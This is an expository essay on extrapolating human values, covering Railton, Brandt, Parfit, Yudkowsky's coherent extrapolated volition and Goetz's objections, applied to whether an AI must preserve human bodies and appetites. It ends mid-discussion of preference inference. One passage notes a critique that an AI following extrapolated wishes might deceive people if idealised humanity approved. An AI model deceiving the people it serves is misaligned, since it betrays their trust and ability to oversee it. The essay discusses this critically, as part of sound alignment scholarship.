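# Extrapolated human values, bodily desires and the preservation of human nature

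## What it means to extrapolate a person's values

To extrapolate a person's values is to work out what that person would want if they were better informed, reasoned better and had time to reflect. Moral philosophers developed the idea to explain what makes something good for someone. It matters to the theory of artificial intelligence because people's actual wishes rest partly on mistakes, and a powerful machine that carried out mistaken wishes exactly could do a lot of damage. Some proposals would therefore have advanced AI act on extrapolated wishes instead. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

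This idea raises a puzzle about the body. Many human desires are embodied, meaning that they arise from or aim at the states and activities of a living body, as hunger and sexual desire do. Suppose people would still want to eat and have sex after ideal reflection, and an AI's job is to give people what they would want after such reflection. Must the AI then keep humans in biological bodies indefinitely, so that people can always eat and have sex? That depends on what it means for a desire to survive reflection and on what exactly a hungry person wants.

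### Lonnie and the glass of milk

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton illustrates extrapolation with Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a familiar drink, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus knows that plenty of clear fluid would soon make Lonnie better and even ease his homesickness. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find drinking it. Given all this, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, that is roughly what it means for clear fluids to be good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie craves.

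Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's actual condition, which can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no use for further information, since he already has all of it, but he might well want the ignorant Lonnie to look for some. The same goes for appetites, since Lonnie-Plus can recommend a drink without being thirsty. So even if a perfectly informed mind would lose interest in food, it would not follow that such a mind would advise hungry people to stop eating.

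Railton also holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus recognizes, and not because Lonnie-Plus thinks they are good. Those facts explain why a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids, perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton ties what is good for a person at a given time to the facts at that time, so Lonnie's interest in clear fluids lasts only as long as his body is short of water. The example settles what a creature with that body should drink, but not whether Lonnie should go on having that kind of body, which somebody would have to ask Lonnie-Plus separately.

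People already do a crude version of this for themselves. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then sees a sign for 7-Up and buys several bottles because the taste is consoling. By morning he is better. After a few more trips like this, he has a settled liking for clear drinks when he is ill, and he may never learn why. Railton thinks this kind of trial and error generally brings people's wants closer to their interests, but he grants that it is unreliable and that plenty of people live a normal life without discovering some of their most basic interests. Extrapolation skips the trial and error and works out what perfect information would have led the person to want.

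### Desires that facts cannot shift

Richard Brandt had proposed a different test a few years earlier, in his book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The test is to confront a desire with the relevant facts, repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would die out. Brandt called the treatment "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, points out that the name is misleading, because Brandt did not mean any clinical school. The treatment uses only facts and logic, and excludes everything else a real therapist might add: personal prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, even relaxation exercises. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells one of Brandt's examples, in which a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los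 Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after the treatment.

Brandt and Railton, whom Loeb (1995) groups together as full-information theorists, treat embodied desires very differently. Brandt accepted that some desires take hold so early and so firmly that no amount of information will extinguish them, and his definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. By this test, a compulsive eater who knows what the eating is doing to him has a rational desire, and so does an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job. Sennett suggests replacing Brandt's two categories with three: irrational desires, which change when the person learns the facts; rational desires, which the facts create or strengthen; and non-rational desires, which the facts don't affect.

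Ordinary hunger looks like a clear case of a non-rational desire. A vivid lecture on nutrition may change what a hungry man orders, but it will not stop him being hungry. Hunger therefore passes Brandt's test about as easily as any desire could. This tells us little, because it shows only that argument cannot remove the desire, not that a reflective person would be glad to have it.

Railton's version is more demanding because it brings in second-order desires. A second-order desire is a desire to have, keep or lose some other desire, as when a smoker wishes that he did not want cigarettes. Murphy (1999), comparing Henry Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, observes that only Railton makes second-order desires part of the test. The compulsive eater shows what difference this makes. His craving survives any quantity of facts, so it passes with Brandt. But if he were fully informed he would presumably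 want himself not to have it, and so it fails with Railton. "Would people still want food and sex on reflection?" can accordingly mean either that the appetites would still be there or that people would want them to be there. Anyone who appeals to extrapolated values needs to say which. (Whether a person has reason to obey an idealised adviser in the first place is a further dispute.)

### Terminal values and conditional desires

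Lonnie's case is easy in one respect, because he wants milk largely as a means to feeling better. New information changes his choice of means, but he still wants to feel better. Philosophers and AI theorists call something a person wants for its own sake a terminal value (philosophers more often say "intrinsic"), and something a person wants for what it leads to an instrumental value. Sennett reports Brandt's test for telling them apart, which is to set aside every thought about a thing's probable consequences and see whether one still wants it. Under this test, few people would still want to swallow a bitter medicine, but many would still want to eat a ripe peach.

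People readily lose instrumental desires when they learn new facts, because each such desire depends on a belief about what leads to what. If people wanted food only as fuel, extrapolation would remove the desire once a better fuel was available. An argument that reflective values support keeping human bodies therefore has to treat eating, or something in it, as a terminal value.

That is still not enough, because a person can want something for its own sake, but only for as long as the desire lasts. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to swim later, when the Moon rises, but only if he still feels like swimming then. Parfit describes such a desire as conditional on its own persistence, and it can be disregarded once it has gone. He contrasts it with an unconditional desire, the wish that Venice never be destroyed. Someone with this wish wants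 Venice saved whether or not he goes on caring about it, and even after he is dead.

Parfit gives a reason to expect appetites to be conditional. Many conditional desires, he says, are ones whose fulfilment we expect to satisfy us, or whose frustration we expect to distress us. Once the desire has gone, we will feel neither the satisfaction nor the distress, so it is natural to stop caring. Thirst fits this well. A thirsty woman wants water, but she does not want to drink at six o'clock whether or not she is thirsty then. We could therefore leave her with no unsatisfied thirst by giving her water or by ending the thirst in some other way, and either is enough as far as the thirst itself is concerned.

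Parfit gives an exception to this pattern from his own life. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer something else. So a desire about one's own life can be unconditional. Someone might likewise want to remain a creature who eats and makes love, even if their future self no longer cares about doing so. This would be a desire about what kind of being to be, rather than simply an appetite, and it could survive reflection or fail to survive it independently of hunger.

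### The obliging drug dealer

Parfit's appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), from the same book, contains a thought experiment that counts against the idea that an AI should preserve appetites simply because satisfying them does people good. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire in itself nor the injection and its after-effects will be pleasant or painful, but the desire will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will have ample supplies of the drug for life, and your days will otherwise go on as before.

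Parfit uses the example against theories that measure how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength, and subtracting unsatisfied ones. On such a theory, the dealer has made your life go much better. Your preference not to be an addict goes unmet, but it is mild, and the long series of intense morning desires, all satisfied, outweighs it. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

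Parfit rejects the obvious repair, which is to ignore any desire that the person would rather not have. Someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state, but would also rather not have that desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If the desire did not count, great pain could not be bad for anyone. Parfit prefers theories based on global desires, meaning desires about a whole life or a considerable part of it. You would globally prefer a life without the addiction, and you would already have taken the morning cravings into account in forming that preference.

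The parallel between hunger and the drug is limited, because most people enjoy eating and most would not choose to lose their appetite. But in both cases, the mere fact that a desire would be satisfied is no reason to create it or keep it in existence. An AI that made people hungry three times a day would not benefit them merely by giving them three more satisfied desires. If appetites are worth keeping, the reason must be the enjoyment, people's global preferences, or something else.

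### Fixed points

A little notation helps with the question whether human values would stay the same under reflection. Let *V* be the set of a person's values, each with some strength, and let *E* be the operation of extrapolation, so that *E(V)* is the set that results when the person holding *V* reflects under ideal conditions. A fixed point of reflection is a set that further reflection leaves unchanged:

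*E(V) = V*

A single desire *d* survives when it belongs to both *V* and *E(V)*, which is a much weaker condition than *V* being a fixed point. Suppose a man values food, his friends and revenge, and reflection removes his desire for revenge. Then *V* = {food, friends, revenge} and *E(V)* = {food, friends}. His desire for food survives, but *V* is not a fixed point. Even if every desire in *V* survived, *V* might still not be a fixed point, because reflection can add new desires or change the strength of old ones. Evidence that people would still want food after reflection therefore does not show that human values as a whole would stay the same.

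The definition also doesn't guarantee that repeated reflection will reach a stable set of values. The sequence *V*, *E(V)*, *E(E(V))* and so on might converge, cycle among several sets of values, or keep changing. A desire that survives the first round may still be lost in a later one, after the values that supported it have disappeared.

Railton suggests in a footnote that one might reach the fully informed Lonnie by a long series of small changes, since it seems clear enough how one new belief would change Lonnie's desires. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which Railton admits is a big "if". If *Eₐ* and *E_b* are the effects of learning two pieces of information, *a* and *b*, on a person's values *V*, then *Eₐ(E_b(V))* must equal *E_b(Eₐ(V))*. Otherwise, a woman who learned *a* before *b* could end up with different values than if she had learned *b* first,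 and there would be no single answer to what she would want on reflection. Railton is untroubled by the milder possibility that an ideally informed person might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and he regards these as equally good answers.

### What a hungry person wants

Even if a desire survives every round of reflection, its implications for bodies remain unclear until we know its object, meaning what would satisfy it. The desire for a meal has at least three possible objects. The first is the experience of the taste, the warmth and the pleasant fullness afterwards. The second is the meal's function of restoring a depleted body. The third is the biological act of a living organism chewing, swallowing and digesting.

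A desire to eat could be for the experience of eating, the restoring of a depleted body, or the biological act itself. In ordinary life these occur together and nobody needs to choose between them, but they can be separated. A hospital drip restores the body without taste or chewing, and a sufficiently vivid dream of dinner supplies the taste without nourishing the body. If the desire is for the experience, anything that produced the same experience would satisfy it, even without a stomach. If it is for restoration, there must be some body that becomes depleted, though it need not be a human one. The desire requires a living biological body only if it is for the biological act.

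People disagree about how to decide between them. In Parfit's discussion of self-interest, a scientist's strongest desire is to solve a certain problem. On a theory that counts only how life feels, falsely believing for the rest of her life that she had solved it would be just as good for her as solving it. On a theory that takes desires about one's life to aim at facts, the false belief would be worse, because she wants to solve the problem. Her desire clearly aims at a fact, but it is much less clear that hunger does, and people may differ.

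"Keeping people human" likewise conflates several aims, and an argument for one is not by itself an argument for the others. Preserving a body means keeping an organism alive, which doctors can do for a patient who has lost all appetite. Preserving an appetite means ensuring that someone continues to have the desire, which might be possible in a being with no organic body. Preserving human nature, in the sense of the evolved traits of body and mind typical of humans, is an aim for the species, and it could be achieved even if everyone now alive died, provided that others like them followed.

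Whether an embodied desire means that an AI must preserve human bodies depends on whether the desire survives reflection and on what satisfying it requires. After reflection, people must still want its object for its own sake, and the desire must either be unconditional or be backed by a wish to keep having it. Its object must also be something that only a living body can supply. Even then, the conclusion covers only people who have the desire, and gives no reason to create more such people.

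## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting on what people would want

Railton and Brandt extrapolated one person at a time, to say what was good or rational for that person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed extrapolating everybody at once, for the practical purpose of giving a superintelligent machine a task that humanity would not come to regret. The document covers only what the machine should aim at, and Yudkowsky treats the engineering as a separate and harder problem. He warns that his ideas go out of date quickly, and he revised part of this one within two days of writing it.

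### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, but says Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred chose A only because he guessed it held the diamond. A friend who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would be doing what Fred asked without helping him.

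So far this is much like the case of Lonnie and his milk, where one missing fact leads to a bad choice. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Today's Fred might not recognise the man who gave the answer. Still, some of his present wishes already apply, such as not wanting anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

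Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can make an extrapolation untrustworthy. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. Fred would agree to box B as soon as someone explained, so the distance is short. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to him only after a long education, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

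### The clauses of the definition

The definition begins with what people would wish if they "knew more" and "thought faster". Knowing more covers the diamond example. Thinking faster includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a design with three ropes and a teddy bear.

The extrapolation also imagines people as "more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. A machine that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The plan would horrify Fred if he hated less, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky uses "humane"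 for what human beings, being human, wish they were, and he wants the machine to extrapolate that wish along with the rest of human psychology.

The next clause, "had grown up farther together", is there because people form their views in company, and a model of someone reflecting alone would get those views wrong. Two more clauses deal with combining people's wishes. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the machine should leave the options open and wait. Where people's wishes conflict, it should weigh their strength and clarity as well as their number, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might offset a minor, muddled one among 60%. Whether different people's reflection would converge at all is disputed. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine must not guess and should instead call a programmer or shut down safely.

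For appetites, the most important clause is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The machine checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition before working out what that volition favours. Yudkowsky's position here matches Railton's rather than Brandt's, since a compulsive eater's craving would carry no weight if the eater wanted it ignored. Ordinary hunger would presumably count, because few people disown it. The last clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

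### Why a veto needs less agreement

Yudkowsky asks for much more agreement before the machine steers humanity towards a narrow future than before it rules one out. A mistaken extrapolation does far more harm when it is used for steering, because people lose every other possible future instead of just one.

The case for caution is stronger when the extrapolated selves are more distant from us. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. On this view, it should be easy for future selves to warn us off something we would regret and hard for them to push us into something we cannot understand.

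The same rule would make the machine slow to take human bodies away. If distant descendants thought bodies were pointless, that would be a weak reason to remove ours, but a clear warning that we would miss our bodies could be reason enough not to. However, the veto also applies to people's own actions, so it could in principle keep someone in a body he wanted to leave. Yudkowsky's revision weakens the protection further. He decided that rules requiring compromise might make the initial design too hard to improve, so he moved them to a list of possible features of a good future, which humanity could adopt or not.

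### What stays fixed

CEV would give a machine the fixed goal of acting on what humanity would want, but what humanity would want can change. In the same way, a solicitor can always do as the client instructs while the client rewrites his will every year. A common reading is instead that CEV freezes present human values and has a machine enforce them for ever. This reading has some basis, because Yudkowsky does want a machine whose goals will not drift as it rewrites its own code. *What I Think, If Not Why*, his 2008 list of positions, describes a machine that could modify itself a billion times in a row without altering its internal values.

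In the 2004 document, even the extrapolation procedure is provisional. Let *V* now stand for the values of everyone alive, and *E₀* for the procedure that the programmers choose at the start. They use *E₀* to determine, among other things, what procedure humanity would prefer to *E₀*. The answer might be an improved version, *E₁*, or a constitution or a legislature. It might also be that people want no such machine, in which case the system shuts itself down. Yudkowsky expects *E₀(V)* to differ from *V*, since one of his aims is for the machine to discover which of our normal practices we would come to regard as we now regard slavery. He also accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results.

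The programmers choose the starting procedure and the people whose minds it first extrapolates. They may not adjust the system once it is running to get results they like better, but they may switch it off before they finally hand over control. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He starts with one procedure for everyone, rather than giving each person their own wish, because humanity could choose to move from the collective arrangement to the individual one but could not move back.

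One passage does support the freezing interpretation. Yudkowsky guesses that the system humanity chooses next will contain a Bill of Rights, and that this might bind every later system forever, even if people changed their minds. He refuses to write one himself because he thinks at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. People's extrapolated wishes could therefore lock in values, even though CEV does not start with any locked in. They could create a permanent right to keep a human body or a permanent right to give one up.

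### Bodies in the 2004 document

Yudkowsky writes little about bodies and never asks the machine to preserve them. He suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition might set a few background rules for the world, which would work like laws of nature. His example of an existing rule is that people age, weaken, lose neurons and die, and he says he would prefer the exact opposite. His long list of things he values in humanity includes "sexuality", along with sympathy and juvenile mischief, but not eating. We can infer little from this about how the machine would behave, because he wrote the list to explain his own motives and deliberately keeps such lists out of the machine's instructions.

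He is more definite that people will change. He thinks something about the far future is certain to horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified the Americans of 1800. One possible shock he describes is a future in which everyone is uploaded, meaning their minds are moved onto computers, whether they like it or not. He neither predicts nor recommends this, but uses it to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. Yet his one piece of advice to humanity after superintelligence arrives is "Take it sloooow", and he jokes that this makes him a neanderthal conservative.

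On its face, Fred's hope of becoming pure energy is also about leaving the body. In Yudkowsky's telling, the hope grows stronger over the years even after Fred learns that such beings are a myth. The hope that survives is presumably to be free of hatred, which Fred could achieve without giving up bodily functions such as digestion.

### Fragile values and appetites

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to extrapolate real human minds rather than have a programmer write a short list of good things. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its guiding goals have "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and metamorals, which are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay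 it until the end of time. A mind that valued our feelings but not what they are about would feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends without having done either. Yudkowsky claims that losing a value would be this bad in more than one case, but not necessarily in every case.

In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky writes human motivation as a sum of components, *U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …*, and supposes that programmers manage to copy only the first ten. The machine would then completely disregard *U₁₁* to *U₂₄₅*. Hunger and sexual desire surely belong on a full list of human drives, so a machine that extrapolates people has to take them into account.

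But this concerns what goes into the extrapolation, and the appetites need not come out at the other end. None of the fatal omissions in *Value is Fragile* is a bodily appetite. When Yudkowsky describes a future that has gone well, he fills it with strange beings who look nothing like him and who pursue pleasures he can't begin to empathise with. A civilisation that had given up eating could fit this description, provided that it had done so for reasons that grew out of human values. (Phil Goetz disputes that anything except a human could have human values in the first place.)

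Including a value in what a machine maximises does not guarantee that any of it will remain. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with a kitchen that a machine scores on meals prepared and customer satisfaction. The score rises with both, yet the best achievable score comes from sacrificing satisfaction completely to produce more meals. A simpler version with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Let *m* be meals and *s* satisfaction, neither of them negative, with *m + s* at most 10, and let the machine maximise *2m + s*. Each unit it moves from satisfaction to meals raises the score by one, so it stops only at *m* = 10 and *s* = 0. A machine that gave the pleasure of eating some positive weight could eliminate it in the same way if something else raised the score more. This toy model shows only that the outcome is possible. To avoid it, extrapolation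 would have to recover both what people value and how they trade their values off against one another, including which ones they would refuse to lose entirely.

### Knowledge that destroys a desire

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises a problem with the first clause of the definition. A hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief, but with another education he might have cared mainly about abstract puzzles in computer science. The post concludes that there is no set of values he "really" wants, because knowledge creates and destroys terminal goals as well as improving his choice of means. Just as people don't watch a film they already know, someone who knew everything would have nothing left to explore or learn. A machine that consulted that person might give curiosity no value.

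A commenter replied that the machine would instead ask the informed self what the present, ignorant self should want. He said he might well advise a friend to see a film he had enjoyed, even if he had no desire to see it again. Railton used the same approach when he had Lonnie-Plus advise Lonnie. Yudkowsky's phrase "our wish if we knew more" does not make clear which question he meant, but the reply fits his account of the veto, in which future selves warn present people about what they will regret.

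Both arguments apply to a woman who has never tasted a mango. Her informed self knows what mango tastes like and so isn't curious about it. The objection is that extrapolation removes her wish to try one, so the machine has no reason to give her a mango. The reply is that her informed self remembers not knowing and can tell her whether the first bite is worth having. The reply seems right here, because someone who cared about her would tell her to eat the mango if it would delight her and warn her if it would make her ill.

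Learning the taste of mango may permanently end her curiosity about it, but learning facts does not remove hunger, so the objection applies more to the desire for new foods than to the desire for food. The advice to try a mango also assumes her existing tongue and appetite, much as Lonnie-Plus's advice assumed Lonnie's existing body.

The reply works less well for the hunter. If learning turns him into a mathematician who considers hunting a waste of time, his advice to his earlier self will probably reflect that opinion, because giving advice does not restore the values he has lost. An informed self who had come to see eating as a chore might likewise advise hungry people to give it up, unless that self took their enjoyment seriously.

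The discussion under the post also raised a related worry that research would become pointless if a machine could already supply every answer. Several commenters replied that a machine concerned with what people want would take this into account and withhold some answers. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2004 that people should invent their own philosophies, and that the machine should not argue with them or display its reasoning. The problem hardly arises with food, since a mango tastes just as good even if many other people have eaten one.

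### The proposal since 2004

Yudkowsky came to regard CEV as a distant goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a restatement last updated by Yudkowsky and other editors in August 2023, calls the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at machine intelligence. It says the first machine should perform some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and CEV might be a target for the second. It also argues against programming a fixed set of values into a superintelligence. Ancient Greeks who did this with their own ideals would have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle, and our descendants may think our ideals are no better.

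Several examples used to explain coherent extrapolated volition involve food. If people agree that they don't want machines to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the choice of toppings. It would also be unhelpful to give vegetarians pepperoni because they would enjoy its taste most. So how much someone would enjoy a food does not determine whether they want it, at least when that enjoyment conflicts with their other values.

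In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky responds to Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one way to combine people's wishes, in which everyone negotiates knowing that a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people want to harm everyone else, and that the harm would be 100 times as bad as the best alternative is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is then at best 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01. This is worse than nothing, so the malicious 1% could demand almost the whole future in return for a deal. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out random dictatorship as the starting point for negotiation. He adds that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

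Recent writers still refer to the idea, but mostly to contrast it with their own proposals. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference entry last edited in April 2026, says the main problems are that such a system would be very hard to build and that human values may not converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the underlying assumption that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help discover.

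*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, also moves away from people's actual choices but objects that CEV makes everything depend on what humanity would want. If idealised humanity approved of well-meant deception, a machine following CEV would deceive people. The paper proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override, but this standard does not cover the body. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. It aims to support many parties pursuing different human goals, so people who want to keep eating would not have to reach agreement with people who want to stop.

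## Phil Goetz's argument that only humans can have human values

Coherent extrapolated volition assumes that a machine can work out what human values imply for minds and circumstances unlike our own. Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, argued in a 2010 essay that this is impossible in principle. He thought a person's values exist only in the working of a particular brain in particular surroundings, so there is no fact about what they would require elsewhere. In 2012 he grouped his objections into three claims: nobody can define human values in the way the project needs, preserving them would be pointless even if somebody could, and enforcing them would do harm.

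### The argument in steps

Goetz thinks philosophers have taken geometry as their model of the mind. In this model, a person's values are statements, like axioms, and reasoning derives conclusions from them. One could then copy the statements into a machine that reasons better, and it would have the same values and serve them more effectively.

Goetz objects that real brains have no such division. Suppose a moth steers by keeping a constant angle to the moon, and therefore circles any lamp it meets. (Goetz admits that this explanation is controversial.) We could say that the moth believes the lamp is the moon, that it wants to keep a certain angle to bright lights, or that it runs a motor programme with no beliefs or wants. Its wiring fits all three descriptions equally well.

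Goetz thinks much human behaviour is similar. In a story he retells, students trained their psychology professor to lecture from the front left corner of the room by looking interested when he moved that way and bored when he moved back. The professor didn't know that his habits had changed. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor had a bias towards the left or a preference for attentive students.

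The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A value consists of knowledge, algorithms and an environment taken together. No principled boundary separates what a brain believes, what it prefers and how it decides.
2. To carry a value over to a new kind of agent or environment, one must decide which parts of the old behaviour expressed a preference and which were errors.
3. No consistent rule separates preference from error.
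4. Combining evidence from many different behaviours does not help, because the missing information is in none of them.
5. Extrapolating human values to a new kind of agent or environment therefore has no defined result.
6. The only consistent way to implement human values is therefore to produce more humans.

Goetz offers step 6 as a reason to give up on putting human values into machines, not as a recommendation. The only alternative he allows is that some values might be absolute, meaning correct for any mind. In that case, he thinks we should use those values and ignore the human ones.

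He also softens step 5 near the end of the essay, saying only that the more an agent and its environment differ from the human case, the more value systems are consistent with human values. This is much more plausible than saying that human values are "undefined" in such cases. It would leave the values of a slightly altered person in a slightly altered world almost as definite as ours.

### Contraception, sugar, snakes and violence

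Goetz's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he defends with examples. He distinguishes an organismal preference, what a creature is moved to seek, from the evolutionary preference behind it, what that motive evolved to secure. If one of the two were always the real value, we would have a rule for telling preferences from errors.

Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet most people don't think that a couple who use a condom are mistaken about what they want. This suggests that the organismal preference is the real one, rather than the evolutionary purpose behind it. Goetz describes Catholic teaching as reaching the opposite conclusion because it puts the underlying purpose first. But if the organismal preference is the real one, a liking for fat, sugar and salt is also a true human value, even where it no longer leads to good nutrition. Goetz expects readers who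 accepted the conclusion about contraception to be less happy with this one.

Suppose that the shape and motion of snakes trigger a fear that evolved to protect people from poisonous ones. If the world later fills up with friendly robot snakes, the organismal rule absurdly treats hostility to them as a value to preserve. In his most provocative case, Goetz claims that men naturally enjoy hitting strangers over the head with sticks and that it takes a lot of social conditioning to stop them. He cannot find a principle for dismissing this as an obsolete way of defending the tribe while counting sex with a condom as the enjoyment of a genuine preference.

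One commenter on the essay accepted the organismal rule in all four cases. He said the liking for sweetness is a real value, but it is a liking for the taste, which a diet cola satisfies almost as well as sugar does. Other values, such as health, may also outweigh it. The same reasoning seems to work for the snakes. People could keep disliking robot snakes and still decide not to destroy them, because they care more about not harming harmless things.

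Goetz agreed that values outweigh one another, but he thought this moved the problem elsewhere. A network of other values outweighs the enjoyment of violence, and such a network can settle into many different stable states. The warriors of the *Iliad* weighed the same enjoyment and came to a different answer. Hector, foreseeing his own death, prays that his son will bring home bloodstained spoils and make his mother glad. In the notation used earlier, *E(V) = V* may have several solutions, and the one that people reach may depend on where they start. The cases therefore give some reason to doubt that a Homeric warrior and a modern pacifist would reach the same answer, though they don't show that reflection gives a particular person no answer.

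Another commenter, Matt Simpson, said that he did not identify with everything his brain does. He saw himself as only part of the system called "Matt Simpson" and did not care about other parts, such as an urge to attack people. This is close to Railton's use of second-order desires. Goetz replied that the values left after removing those parts could not honestly be called human values, since human values are the ones humans have "in all their meaty messiness". He added that the disowned values might be like the specialist players in American football, who are vital in a few situations. His first reply is largely about the meaning of "human values", and Yudkowsky's term "humane" already separates the endorsed values from the full set.

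The 2012 summary adds a harder case. Yudkowsky had suggested keeping human values but removing time discounting, the tendency to care less about things the later they come. Goetz answered that the discount rate is itself one of those values. For example, a sweet might be worth 10 units of enjoyment to someone now but cause a toothache worth −30 in ten years. If he discounts the future by 15% a year, the toothache counts today for 30 × 0.85¹⁰, or about 5.9, and he eats the sweet. Without discounting, it counts for the full 30, and he refuses. Someone has to decide whether his impatience is a flaw in his reasoning or part of what he wants, and that decision determines whether his reflective self eats sweets.

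Goetz also denied that people have terminal values. He thinks human values form a network with no top or bottom, where each supports the others and any of them can change. If he is right, nobody can justify preserving human bodies by saying that eating is a terminal value. A commenter objected that the distinction between ends and means applies to any agent that pursues goals, however its brain is built. That seems true of a single decision, such as crossing the road to reach a bakery, but it doesn't follow that a person has the same ends throughout life.

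### Alice and the sweets

Goetz did not prove his fourth premise, that observing more behaviour would not supply the missing information. Eight years later, Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) gave something close to a proof. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what someone wants by watching what they do.

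It describes a person with three mathematical objects. The policy *π* specifies what she does in each situation. The reward function *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much she values each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns values into behaviour, and so contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if *p(R) = π*. The model assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

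Suppose that Alice eats every sweet anyone offers her. Three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| How Alice chooses | Value of eating | Value of refusing | What Alice does | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the action she values most | 1 | 0 | Eats | Offer her sweets |
| She picks the action she values least | −1 | 0 | Eats | Keep sweets away from her |
| She eats from fixed habit, whatever her values | 0 | 0 | Eats | Nothing, since she has no values to serve |

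The general theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p(R) = π*. To prove it, choose a planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. Alice's behaviour is therefore compatible with her caring only about opera. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

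A wrong guess can lead to large regret, which is the gap between the best result a person could have had, by her own values, and the result she gets. The paper applies an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the maximum possible. In Alice's case the maximum is 2, when she gets an outcome worth −1 to her and could have had one worth 1. If the machine tosses a coin to decide whether she gets a sweet, the expected outcome is worth 0 to her, so the expected regret is 1, the lowest the machine can guarantee.

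*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, explains how preferences differ from physics when two theories make identical predictions. If a rival to general relativity made exactly the same predictions, it would make no practical difference which one we used. But two accounts of Alice's preferences that predict the same behaviour may imply opposite ways of helping her.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

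It seems far-fetched that Alice hates sweets and always does the opposite of what she wants. Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Surprisingly, the paper argues that this principle doesn't help here.

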